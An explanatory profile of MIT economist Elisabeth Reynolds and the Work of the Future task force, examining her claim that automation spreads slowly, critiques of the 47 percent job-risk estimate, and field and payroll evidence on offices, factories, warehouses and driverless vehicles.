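# Elisabeth Reynolds on the slow spread of automation and the institutions that decide who gains

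## What Reynolds claims, and the forecasts she was answering

Elisabeth Reynolds is a professor of the practice at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies manufacturing, innovation and regional economies. From 2018 she was executive director of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, a university-wide inquiry into how robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) affect jobs. She wrote its 2020 final report with the task force's chairs, the economist David Autor and the engineering professor David Mindell. She holds that new technology changes work profoundly but gradually, often over decades. She also holds that most American workers gained little from forty years of rising productivity because the country let its labor market institutions decay.

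### From industrial policy to the task force

Reynolds came to automation through industrial and regional policy. Before her doctorate at MIT, she directed the city advisory practice of a non-profit that works on job growth in inner cities, according to the MIT Department of Urban Studies and Planning's *Elisabeth Reynolds*. She then ran the MIT Industrial Performance Center, which studies innovation and industrial change, from 2010 to 2021. From 2021 to October 2022, she served at the White House National Economic Council as special assistant to the president for manufacturing and economic development. She worked there on supply chains and industrial strategy, according to the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Future of Manufacturing*. She has since returned to MIT, and in 2025 she testified to Congress on AI in manufacturing.

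She also has a commercial tie to Tulip, which sells software for factory operations and names her as a strategic advisor. Tulip presents its products as tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Reynolds recommends the same use of technology, so the tie is relevant to what she now says about AI in factories.

MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, convened the task force in the spring of 2018. More than 20 faculty members from 12 departments took part. Reif asked them to study how emerging technologies relate to work, look for policies that would spread prosperity, and help ground public discussion in realistic expectations of technology. The task force published an interim report in the fall of 2019 and its final report in November 2020.

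That final report, *The Work of the Future* (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020), draws six conclusions. Technology replaces some work and creates other work, without abolishing work altogether. Its effects are momentous but gradual. Rising productivity has not raised most incomes, because institutions and policies "have fallen into disrepair". The other three are recommendations to reform those institutions to improve job quality, train workers throughout their lives, and invest publicly in innovation. Reynolds signed all six, but they are joint conclusions, and other task force members ran most of the studies behind them.

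### Two claims and the link between them

The claim about pace concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version to widespread use in firms. Autor and colleagues describe this in stages. Someone invents a technology, someone else turns it into a product, firms fit the product into how they work, and their competitors follow. The workforce doesn't change much until then. This often takes decades. In 2020, the task force found that the largest effects on work came less from robots or AI than from the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing, which were all decades old by then.

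A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine usually takes over some of them while a person keeps the rest. This task-level automation can make the worker more productive, which economists call augmentation. A roofer with a pneumatic nail gun, for example, no longer swings a hammer but still hangs the shingles, and hangs more of them. Other machines, such as self-checkout kiosks, displace workers while adding little to productivity. Reynolds and her colleagues call these "so-so technologies", a phrase they borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

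Besides augmentation, Autor and colleagues give two reasons why automation has not shrunk total employment. Higher productivity brings extra income, which people spend on things that other people must make or do, and new kinds of work appear. By their count, 63 percent of jobs in new occupational titles in 2018 had not yet been "invented" in 1940. They also caution that no economic law guarantees that new work will match the old work lost, a point that optimistic retellings tend to omit.

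The claim about distribution depends on labor institutions, the laws, organizations and norms that set the rules of the labor market. They include unions, minimum wages, unemployment insurance and training systems. The report's third conclusion attributes lagging incomes to the decay of these institutions, but the chapter behind it says that no single cause accounts for the outcome and names three: digital technology that favored the highly educated, trade with low-wage countries, and weakened institutions. The authors single out weakened institutions because other rich countries went through much the same technology and trade and did better by their workers, and the claim about distribution rests mostly on that comparison.

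The two claims are linked because, if machines spread slowly, governments and employers have years to repair the institutions before the machines are everywhere. The authors say so directly, but they also write in the same report that "we have no time to spare", which is consistent because slow reforms have to start early. Reynolds's account of who gains could still be right if AI spread much faster than she expected. It would then matter more, but the years she was counting on for repair would be gone. Even slow adoption doesn't guarantee repair, since the report describes American institutions weakening over four decades in which technology was also spreading gradually.

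### Her own statements, 2019 to 2022

Reynolds's public remarks stay close to this line, with some differences of emphasis. "There is a lot of alarmist rhetoric about how the robots are coming," she said when the interim report appeared, as quoted by Dizikes in *A new MIT report examines how to make technology to work for society*. She added that MIT's job was to cut through the hype. In the interim report (2019), the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future opens with the same phrase, followed by similar claims such as "AI will mean the end of work". It then acknowledges that people who believe these claims have reason to worry, given what had happened to ordinary pay since 1980.

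Reynolds set out her own reading of that report in *7 Key Insights From The New MIT Report on The Future of Work*. She argued that an aging population will make workers scarce, so the problem to solve is the quality of jobs, not their number. She wrote that robots were moving from factories into warehouses, shops, farms and hospitals, and would "certainly displace a lot of relatively low-paid work", but slowly. She called AI's broader impact uncertain, because machine learning reaches highly educated work as well as routine work and improves as it is used. Her statement that most applications automated only part of an occupation described the situation "today".

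Her best-known estimate dates from November 2020, when she said at an event the day after the final report came out that adoption takes time and "we're just at the beginning of a 30- to 40-year cycle". Axios quoted the remark in *The robo-job apocalypse is being delayed*. Taken literally, the cycle would end between about 2050 and 2060. The estimate is best read as a judgment based on the history of earlier technologies. It is hard to test early because it is consistent with both a slow first decade and a fast second one.

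She repeated the argument to chief information officers, the executives who buy technology for large companies, at a symposium of MIT's business school. CIO Dive's report on the talk listed her titles at both the White House and the Industrial Performance Center. She held both posts only in 2021, so the talk probably took place that year. She told the audience that technologies were "unfolding gradually" and that disruption mostly happened to tasks, not occupations. She linked this to policy, saying the slow pace "gives us some hope and opportunity to adjust". She also said that technology tends to complement educated workers and replace the tasks of less educated ones, so a job that survives may still get worse.

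### The 47 percent estimate

Much of the alarm that Reynolds was answering went back to a figure from *The Future of Employment* (2013). In that paper, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerization. Newspapers and politicians often repeated the figure as a prediction that machines would soon take nearly half of all jobs, but Frey and Osborne had measured something narrower.

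They started from a US government database that describes what each occupation requires, and kept 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 they felt most confident about and labelled each by hand as 1 if state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They then described every occupation using nine scores from the database, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The scores stood for three "engineering bottlenecks", the kinds of work they thought would be hardest to automate: perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence.

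A statistical model learned from the 70 labelled cases how the scores went with the labels. For an occupation with scores *x* it computes a number *f(x)* and turns this into a probability of being automatable:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

An *f* of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and larger values push it toward 1. Frey and Osborne applied the model to all 702 occupations and classed those with a probability of 0.7 or higher as high risk. The 47 percent is the share of employment in those occupations. Another 19 percent was in the middle band and 33 percent in the low one.

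Trained on half of the labelled occupations, the model sorted the other half with a score of 0.894, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the test measured agreement with the researchers' own labels, and they did not check any occupation against a job that a machine had taken over. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the study, finds that its main weakness is the subjective labelling of occupations as fully automatable.

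The estimate was not a forecast of unemployment either. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they took the jobs of 2010 as given, which ruled out new ones. But journalists were only partly to blame for the misreading, because in the same paper Frey and Osborne suggested "perhaps a decade or two" as the horizon and invited readers to treat the probabilities as a rough timeline.

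The first big revision was to estimate automation risk from individual workers' tasks instead of whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different things, and that even in "high risk" occupations many people do work that machines handle badly, such as dealing with customers face to face. They used an international survey that asks workers about their tasks, and their estimate of the share of automatable jobs in the United States was 9 percent, down from 47 percent. The average across 21 countries was also 9 percent. They argued that even this figure would overstate the losses, because workers can switch tasks, new technology creates jobs of its own, and firms take it up slowly because of cost, law and custom. The last reason is also Reynolds's claim about pace, and they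 gave it four years before the final report. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used the same survey with finer occupational categories and estimated about 14 percent. They wrote the study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The estimates of 9 and 14 percent are not necessarily more accurate than the estimate of 47 percent. A decade after their first paper, Frey and Osborne replied in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that counting the tasks a machine can do is a flawed method. Lamplighters lost their jobs although nobody built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost, because electric lighting changed the work so that they were no longer needed. A count of tasks would have wrongly classified their jobs as safe. The objection also applies to Reynolds, since she relies on the observation that technology mostly acts on tasks.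 It is a weaker objection to her claim that automation spreads slowly, because reorganizing work in this way is one of the things that take so long.

The risk scores have so far been of some use in predicting which occupations would fall behind, but of very little use in predicting whether there would be work. Employment rose between 2012 and 2019 in all 21 countries examined in the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). It rose by only 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 18 percent in the safer half.

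In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a newer check that covers the arrival of generative AI, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores with changes in US employment from 2019 to 2024 for 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk ones, while low-risk occupations did better. Pay rose in every group. The sample is small enough that one occupation can shift a group's average. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent, as the scores would suggest, but the number of fashion models, also rated high-risk, more than doubled. Without fashion models, the average loss in the high-risk group would be about 6 percent.

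Broady and colleagues review the three bottlenecks to automation identified in 2013 and conclude that robotics and language models have narrowed all of them, a technical finding that is more awkward for both camps. The lower estimates of 2016 and 2018 used the same expert judgments as the 47 percent estimate, so they reflect what machines could do in the early 2010s. They were a good answer to the panic of that decade, but they cannot show that today's AI threatens only a tenth of jobs.

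### What she does not claim

Reynolds does not say that jobs are safe. Autor and colleagues expect some occupations to shrink or vanish, and they recall the lasting job losses in steel, mining and textile towns. Reynolds's own 2019 summary lists technology among the causes of the rise in inequality. Her remarks about tasks do not rule out that machines may one day do whole jobs, and the decades-long cycle she describes leaves that possibility open.

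Reynolds does not treat slow diffusion as good news in itself. If firms bring the new machines into "the labor institutions of today", the three authors write, the result will resemble recent decades, with downward pressure on wages, skills and benefits and a labor market split further between good and bad jobs. On that view, a worker can keep her job through the whole 30 or 40 years and still end up worse off.

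## Office work: one insurer's case and the employment data since

Reynolds led one of the task force's field studies, *Digital Transformation in a White Collar Firm* (Reynolds, Waldman Brown and Ryan, 2021), which examined how a multinational insurer with about 70,000 employees automated parts of its office work. The researchers held roughly 25 interviews between the spring of 2019 and the summer of 2020 with staff in IT, human resources, legal claims, training and the internal help desk. The unnamed firm also gave them records from a retraining program. Its managers knew of forecasts like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, but the firm had seen nothing on that scale.

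### Why the software did less than the consultants promised

The insurer had started with robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out fixed, rule-based steps, often on top of older systems. RPA replaced more than 60 workers in 2018, or roughly one in a thousand, though consultants had talked of savings in the billions. One manager said the firm had expected to automate "processes 1-9, when actually it was just 2-4". People with the same job did it in different ways, which software that follows one set of rules cannot handle. RPA also tied the firm to its old systems. Once the firm had automated an old claims engine, even a small improvement to the engine could break the automation.

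Chatbots worked better, but only on the simplest questions. The help desk handled about 500,000 requests a year from the firm's own employees. Its first bot, in 2018, reset passwords, and later ones did chores such as syncing calendars, but a broken laptop still needed a person. A 15-minute call cost about $20 in staff time, while a bot could do a simple chore for $1.50 or less. One director estimated that 300,000 of the yearly requests were suitable for automation and that the firm might automate 30 percent of those. That comes to 90,000 requests, or 18 percent of the total, and would free 30 to 40 people.

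The most successful project checked bills from outside lawyers. The insurer paid about $1.1 billion a year in legal fees and expenses, and 20 to 30 auditors, most of them former attorneys or finance staff, read the bills line by line for charges it should not pay. The project team began by asking only whether a law firm could charge for photocopying. Even that was difficult, because 12,000 claims staff had typed up the bills in their own words, and photocopying might appear as "duplicating" or "Xeroxing".

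The project needed data scientists, programmers and auditors, who had barely worked together before. When the developers mapped how the auditors made decisions, they found eight different patterns, and it took eight months to get the auditors to agree on one. The agreement itself saved money. Then the team discovered that the model received its data only after the firm had paid the bills, so they had to rearrange the payment process, which one team member called harder than building the AI. The first version was 13 percent accurate, and a later one reached 85 percent. Almost half of the auditors had said it would never work. They changed their minds after the firm ran the tool at the end of the process, where it caught charges they had missed.

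The tool saved an extra $1 million within six months, and the firm expected $3 million to $4 million over the rest of the year. The task force's final report (MIT, 2020) described annual savings in the millions, but that figure was probably still partly a projection. Some managers had imagined doing without auditors altogether, but the department hired five more people because the tool flagged more suspicious charges than the existing staff could check.

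Insurance agents also kept their jobs. A decade earlier, the firm had expected online sales to replace its in-person agents, but their number held roughly steady because many customers wanted to talk to someone before they bought. Signing up a customer took about half an hour instead of an hour, so agents could spend more time selling, and their commissions rose. Executives still expected the number of agents to fall eventually, as customers became more comfortable buying online.

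### Fewer hires instead of mass layoffs

By July 2020, help desk requests had grown by 15 to 20 percent with no increase in staff. Nobody there had lost a job to a chatbot, but the desk would probably have hired more people without the new software, and those people do not appear in any count of layoffs. Reynolds and colleagues found this pattern in several departments. The final report points out that layoffs and hiring slowdowns both leave a department smaller but have very different effects on workers.

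Suppose that 10 percent of a department's staff leave each year, for retirement or other jobs, and the firm refills none of the posts. A department of 100 has 90 people after one year, 81 after two, and about 59 after five:

100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59

The department has shrunk by two-fifths without the firm dismissing anyone. Existing employees may notice little beyond the change in their tasks. The reduction hurts people who would have applied for jobs there, many of them at the start of their careers, and none of them can identify the particular job they lost.

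The insurer did dismiss people in large numbers when it reorganized its software development. Between 2016 and 2018, it moved to Agile, a method in which small mixed teams build and test in short cycles. Engineers now worked out the technical requirements themselves, so the firm no longer needed the analysts who used to write them up. The change put 2,134 jobs at risk. Of the people in them, 1,301 stayed with the firm and 832 left. About 70 percent of those who left, or around 580 people, did so involuntarily, many times the number that RPA replaced in 2018.

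Reynolds and colleagues treat this separately from automation, since no machine took over the analysts' tasks. That is fair as a description of the mechanism, but it understates the harm technology did, because the Agile move was part of the same digital overhaul. The analysts were in much the same position as the lamplighters in Frey and Osborne's example, whose jobs disappeared because the work around them had changed.

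Retraining helped few of them. About 6 percent of the threatened employees graduated from the firm's three-month programming course, which had room for only about a fifth of its applicants. The firm estimated that dismissing one of these employees and hiring a replacement cost about $2,600, while retraining and keeping one saved $37.

The study shows in detail how this happened at one firm, but not how common it is. The interviews covered only people who worked at the firm, not those it had dismissed or never hired. The insurer was also growing and wanted to double in size, so it could easily absorb spare workers, and before the pandemic it was recruiting in a tight labor market. A shrinking firm with the same software might have laid people off. The authors ask what will happen to smaller insurers that cannot afford the technology or the training.

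Hospitals offer some support for a wider pattern. At a large healthcare system described in the final report, one executive thought RPA could replace 50 to 60 percent of human resources work, but there were "13 different ways of doing things because there are 13 different departments". The system reduced jobs mainly by eliminating open positions. Medical transcriptionists were an exception. Electronic records made their skills redundant, and the hospitals let many of them go. By January 2026, David Autor said that the occupation had pretty much disappeared, in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*

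### What generative AI has changed since 2020

Several technical premises of the 2020 report are now out of date. It described the AI then in use as narrow, meaning each system could solve only a limited number of specific problems, and it called adapting to entirely new situations "an enormous challenge". One member of the insurer's AI team thought general AI was decades or even centuries away. AI for office work is no longer narrow in this sense. A single language model can now draft, summarize, write code and answer questions on almost any subject, without a special dataset for each task. It would recognize "duplicating" and "Xeroxing" as the same charge from the start, but it could not determine which of the insurer's auditors' eight ways of working was right.

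The economics of automation have also changed. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, written with Damian Saccocio, compares custom-built vision systems with general-purpose language models. An earlier study by their group covered about 1,000 visual tasks, such as checking ingredients for spoilage, and found that the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for all of them. A custom system costs roughly the same to build for a corner bakery as for a bread factory, but it saves the factory far more labor, so small firms had little reason to buy one. A general-purpose language model has a much lower starting cost, which removes one of the main causes of slow diffusion, particularly for small firms.

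Checking the output is still expensive. In the group's newer research, experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and the best models produced work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. If a firm cannot tell in advance which third will need changes, it has to pay someone to check all of it. The insurer's auditors had the same problem with a tool that was right 85 percent of the time.

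Thompson and Saccocio point out that an average of two-thirds could mean that AI does some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at the same task only some of the time. In the first case, a firm can hand over the reliable tasks once it has identified them, but in the second, someone has to keep checking the work. They write that getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step, and they see AI as a collaborator rather than a replacement for most tasks. They also say that AI is improving steadily across most tasks at once, which makes it unlikely that a whole occupation will disappear overnight.

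The organizational obstacles have changed less than the technology. An MIT group followed generative AI for three years in more than fifty companies, including insurers. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report that workers resisted when employers applied AI to tasks they enjoyed, and that the tools were easier to introduce where everyone wanted a bottleneck gone. Users still needed enough expertise to judge the output. Employers also had to guard against a new temptation for workers to hand in AI-generated work that looks impressive but hides a lack of understanding. Ben Armstrong now runs the center Reynolds used to run, but she is not an author of the report. She does not appear to have said publicly what generative AI will do to office jobs, and her recent statements on AI concern manufacturing.

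Workers took up AI far faster than a cycle of 30 to 40 years would suggest. Little more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, Autor said that at least half of workers use AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot has adopted AI, but her firm may not have changed how it assigns work or how many people it hires. The task force counts those later changes as part of diffusion, and the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied were still experimenting with them. Reynolds's claim about pace now looks wrong for individual use but still plausible for the reorganization of firms.

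### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI were replacing office workers quickly, the change should appear in payroll data. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over their tasks.

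Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose only slightly less, by about 4 percent, in the most exposed group. Several other studies of the American labor market have also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, compared with the 110 there would be if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest. The reported gap is therefore 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Because people aged 22 to 25 hold only about 7 percent of the jobs in the sample, their losses barely affect the total.

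The gap arises because firms have hired fewer young workers into the most exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers already in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. Reynolds and colleagues described the same mechanism at the insurer, and it now appears across thousands of firms. Customer service representatives are one of the clearest cases. Slow adoption protects people who already have jobs much better than it protects people looking for their first one. Armstrong and Shah found companies using AI to help novices learn faster, but this does little for novices who are not hired.

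How much of the gap AI has caused is in dispute, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap without claiming to have measured AI's effect. The biggest complication is education. In firms they can follow back to 2018, young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks that to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the fall from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Graduates may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

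The timing also makes it harder to attribute the gap to AI. Autor points out that employment of software developers peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, and that employment growth among young people has slowed in every sector. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. They reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old relative position by November 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also find that the declines are mainly in occupations where people use AI to hand over whole tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. General weakness in hiring would not obviously produce that pattern, so AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

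The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Government administrative data show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

More recent figures are consistent with this. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP and Stanford, that employment in highly exposed occupations grew by 0.1 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 1.1 percent in the least exposed. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs fell by 3 percent, the 34th consecutive month of decline. By October, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* also showed faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

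### Forecasts of white-collar job loss

Some forecasts go much further than the data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI could replace or eliminate nearly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in technology, finance, law and consulting, according to Harvard Gazette's *Will your job survive AI?* (2025). Executives at Ford and JPMorgan Chase also predicted large job losses. Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, expects AI to change most jobs without eliminating them, but thinks the change will probably come "faster than we realize", as MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* reported in October 2026. He shares Reynolds's view that technology mostly changes jobs from within, but expects the change sooner than she does. Amodei and Curto Millet both work for companies that sell AI, so neither is disinterested.

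Amodei picked the group in which the payroll data show a problem, but a gap of 19 percent is far from half, and it measures how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind their peers, whatever the cause. The gap grew by about four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach 50 percent in about seven more years, which is slower than the alarming forecasts imply but much faster than a cycle of 30 to 40 years.

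The rate could easily change. Cheaper and more reliable models would lower the cost of checking, which now holds firms back, and employers might move from leaving jobs unfilled to dismissing people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one early sign of such dismissals. A 2026 study by Hyman and others found suggestive evidence that college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California have been laid off at higher rates.

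## Factories, warehouses and driverless vehicles: field studies and what followed

Before the pandemic, factory managers in Germany and the United States told task force researchers that the next big job losses would come in offices. The German managers said that forty years of automation had already removed every factory job they could cut. These interviews were part of one of three studies of physical work that support the claim that automation spreads slowly. Reynolds was an interviewer on the factory study, and others connected with the task force wrote the warehouse and vehicle studies.

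### Small manufacturers

For *Manufacturing in America* (2020), Berger, Sanneman and colleagues visited 44 companies in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona between 2018 and early 2020. Ten were divisions of multinationals, and 34 were small and medium-sized manufacturers with fewer than 500 workers. Firms of that size employ 43 percent of American manufacturing workers. The team asked each firm what technology it had bought in the past five years and what had happened to the person who ran the old machine. They had read forecasts like Frey and Osborne's and expected to find firms bringing in robots.

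The researchers found 105 robots at one Ohio auto supplier. The company had grown quickly after Japanese suppliers bought it, and its Ohio workforce had risen from 120 to 260. The other small firms had bought five robots in total over five years, three of them in Arizona.

The team's count of robots left out computer-controlled (CNC) cutting machines and the small vehicles that carry parts around a plant. Almost every firm had bought new machines or software. At a maker of pipe repair parts, one CNC machine did the work of six older ones, so a factory without robots could still have automated a good deal.

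These firms had few robots mainly because of the kind of orders they get. Most are suppliers that make many different parts in small batches, and the robots on sale were hard to switch from one job to another. An Arizona company took almost seven years to work out which single operation its robot did well. A firm that sold parts to Tesla said it would have bought a robot if it had known four years earlier how much Tesla would order, but Tesla made no long-term commitment.

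The price of the robot is also only about a quarter of what it costs to install one. The rest pays for programming and for the equipment around it, such as conveyors, cameras and safety fences. The time a firm needs to recover its money is:

payback in years = installed cost ÷ (hours of use per year × saving per hour)

Suppose a robot costs $50,000, programming and integration bring the total to $200,000, and the robot saves $40 for every hour it runs. A large factory that runs it for 2,000 hours a year saves $80,000 a year and recovers the cost in two and a half years. A small supplier with only 500 hours of suitable work saves $20,000 a year and needs ten years, far longer than its customers usually commit to. Halving the cost of programming and integration would cut the supplier's wait to 6.25 years, while halving the price of the robot would cut it only to 8.75.

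AI that makes robots easier to program could therefore help small firms more than cheaper robots would. Barbara Humpton, the head of Siemens USA, gave an example in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *AI in Manufacturing* (2025). She said she had typed a request to sort items by size, and the computer wrote the code that made the machinery do it. However, Siemens sells such systems, and firms that use them still need someone to build the conveyors and fences.

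The workers in Berger's study had mostly done well. When MIT researchers returned to 21 companies they had first studied in 2012, all but two had more workers and more business. Firms tended to keep old machines, including milling machines from the 1940s, running beside the new ones, which left work for people who knew only the old equipment. When the manager of the pipe-parts firm told her operators to learn the new machines, retire or leave, a few refused. She fired none of them, because there was still work to do on the manual machines.

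But the sample was heavily skewed toward successful firms. The researchers had drawn the original small firms from a list of manufacturers that had doubled their revenue and added jobs between 2004 and 2008, and they could revisit only those still in business. They could not interview any supplier that had closed because a more automated rival underbid it. The study is good evidence of why small firms put off buying robots, but much weaker evidence that automation doesn't eliminate jobs. Some of the larger companies in it had bought technology to employ fewer people.

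National figures since then show no rush to buy robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 34,000 industrial robots installed in the United States in 2024, 9 percent fewer than in 2023. China installed about 295,000 in 2024. These totals include large firms, so they are weak evidence about small ones, but Reynolds still described small manufacturers as hesitant in 2025.

### Warehouses

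Mehta and Levy (2020), in *Warehousing, Trucking, and Technology*, studied an industry in which technology had created more jobs than it removed. They questioned automation suppliers, warehouse managers and company leaders. Online shopping had increased the demand for warehouse work because workers now had to pick individual items, such as a toy or a bottle, off shelves for each household. Employment in warehousing and storage had more than doubled since 2000, to 1.1 million.

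The industry used much less automation than its publicity suggested. Autor and colleagues cite a 2019 trade survey in which 80 percent of respondents used software to manage their warehouses and 86 percent used barcode scanners, but only 15 percent used autonomous mobile robots. By one measure, warehouse workers were less productive in 2019 than in 2000, probably because handling single items takes more labor than moving pallets. Commercial robots could not yet reliably remove the plastic wrap from a pallet.

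Levy and Mehta did not expect this to last. The final report, drawing on their work, estimated that robots that could endanger picking and packing jobs were three to five years away, or between 2023 and 2025. It added that older warehouses would take longer to install them, and some industry leaders expected the technology itself to take longer. Mehta and Levy also predicted that in eight to ten years, between 2028 and 2030, automation would be strong enough to reduce the total number of jobs in logistics. That is much sooner than the end of Reynolds's cycle of 30 to 40 years.

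The survey also counted companies instead of workers, which understates the importance of automation if the largest employers adopt it first. Amazon, one of the largest, was already using mobile robots to carry shelves to human pickers by 2020. In the summer of 2025, it announced its millionth robot, when it had about 1.5 million employees. That spring, it had introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch that, according to Amazon, could pick and stow about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. The forecast of three to five years was therefore about right for the technology, though Vulcan was then working at only a couple of sites.

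In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the American workforce, so Amazon would avoid filling more than 600,000 jobs. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. If the plan goes ahead, most of the jobs will be lost through fewer openings rather than mass dismissals, as at the insurer Reynolds described, but on a much larger scale.

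Roughly 1.8 million people worked in American warehousing in 2025, many more than when Mehta and Levy wrote but fewer than at the peak in 2022. The decline followed the end of the pandemic boom in online shopping, so robots are not the obvious cause. Still, the rapid job growth that Mehta and Levy described seems to be over.

### Driverless vehicles

The vehicle study was a technical assessment, without a survey or a program of site visits. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) reviewed industry forecasts and earlier research and drew on their own engineering experience. They had good reason to distrust the forecasts. In 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in a self-driving car within five years. Eight years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had shown that its cars could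 run without a driver across a large area of Chandler, Arizona, where the weather is sunny and dry.

Leonard and colleagues expected the technology to spread one region at a time. A car that drives well in Chandler relies on detailed maps of Chandler, and it may not handle snow or recognize a hand wave from another driver. They predicted that widespread use of vehicles with no safety driver would take at least a decade, and longer in rural areas and places with cold winters. The final report predicted only "limited use by 2030", even for trucks, which it described as one of the easier cases.

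For trucks, the age of the fleet adds another delay. A heavy truck stays on the road for an average of 14 years, so in a fleet of constant size, owners replace about 7 percent of trucks each year:

1 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.07

If every new truck from now on were driverless, 36 percent of the fleet would be driverless after five years and half after seven. If only one new truck in four were driverless, the share after five years would be 9 percent. This calculation probably overstates how long it would take for drivers to be affected, because long-haul companies tend to use their newest trucks the most, and owners might scrap old trucks early if driverless ones were much cheaper to run.

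The slow replacement of existing cars gives taxi drivers little protection, because a robotaxi company builds its own new fleet and does not have to wait for anyone's car to wear out. Each of its cars can also work more hours a week than one driver.

By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year earlier. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of 5,000 drivers. Leonard and colleagues counted 370,400 jobs for taxi drivers, ride-hailing drivers and chauffeurs in 2018, so the national effect was small. But if rides kept doubling every year, robotaxis would do the work of 80,000 drivers by early 2030, more than a fifth of that total. Rides may not keep growing that fast, and all six areas have mild winters.

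Driverless trucks have made less progress. Aurora, an American developer, began commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with no one in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an observer in that seat at the truck maker's request, although the software still did the driving. In early 2026, it planned to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. The United States had nearly two million heavy-truck drivers in 2018.

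The forecast of "limited use by 2030" still looks good for trucks. Leonard and colleagues were also right that robotaxis would spread city by city. Berger's team was too skeptical when it wrote, in the same year, that fully autonomous vehicles would arrive "many years from now, if ever". National averages can hide local effects, since taxi drivers in San Francisco already compete with driverless cars.

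Leonard and colleagues hoped that a slow transition would let older drivers retire while younger workers trained for new jobs, such as managing vehicles remotely. They were less sure that these would be good jobs, and thought the outcome would depend partly on policy. Autor and colleagues found advertisements for site supervisors and sensor technicians that offered middle-range salaries without requiring a four-year degree. These few advertisements show that such jobs exist, but not how many drivers they could employ.

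### Reynolds before Congress in 2025

On February 12, 2025, Reynolds testified to a House subcommittee about AI in manufacturing, in a more urgent tone than in 2020. She said the country was in the middle of "the next industrial revolution" and had a chance to rebuild its industrial base, but its manufacturers were behind in adopting technology. Many small firms were reluctant to change how they worked even where digital tools would pay for themselves.

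According to the record published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, her first recommendation was to speed up adoption by small and medium-sized manufacturers. She wanted federal money to match state programs like those in Indiana, Massachusetts and Michigan. She also wanted the government to give its large contractors a reason to help their suppliers adopt AI. Berger's study supports this second proposal. It found that many small firms bought machines only when they had a new contract, and several had paid for equipment with income from defense work.

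She also called for more training and apprenticeships, finance to help start-ups build their first factories, and more research into production methods. She suggested a larger role for the Manufacturing USA institutes, a federal program for advanced production. This proposal fits the earlier evidence less well, because Berger's team had found that only one company it studied had dealt with the institutes in any significant way.

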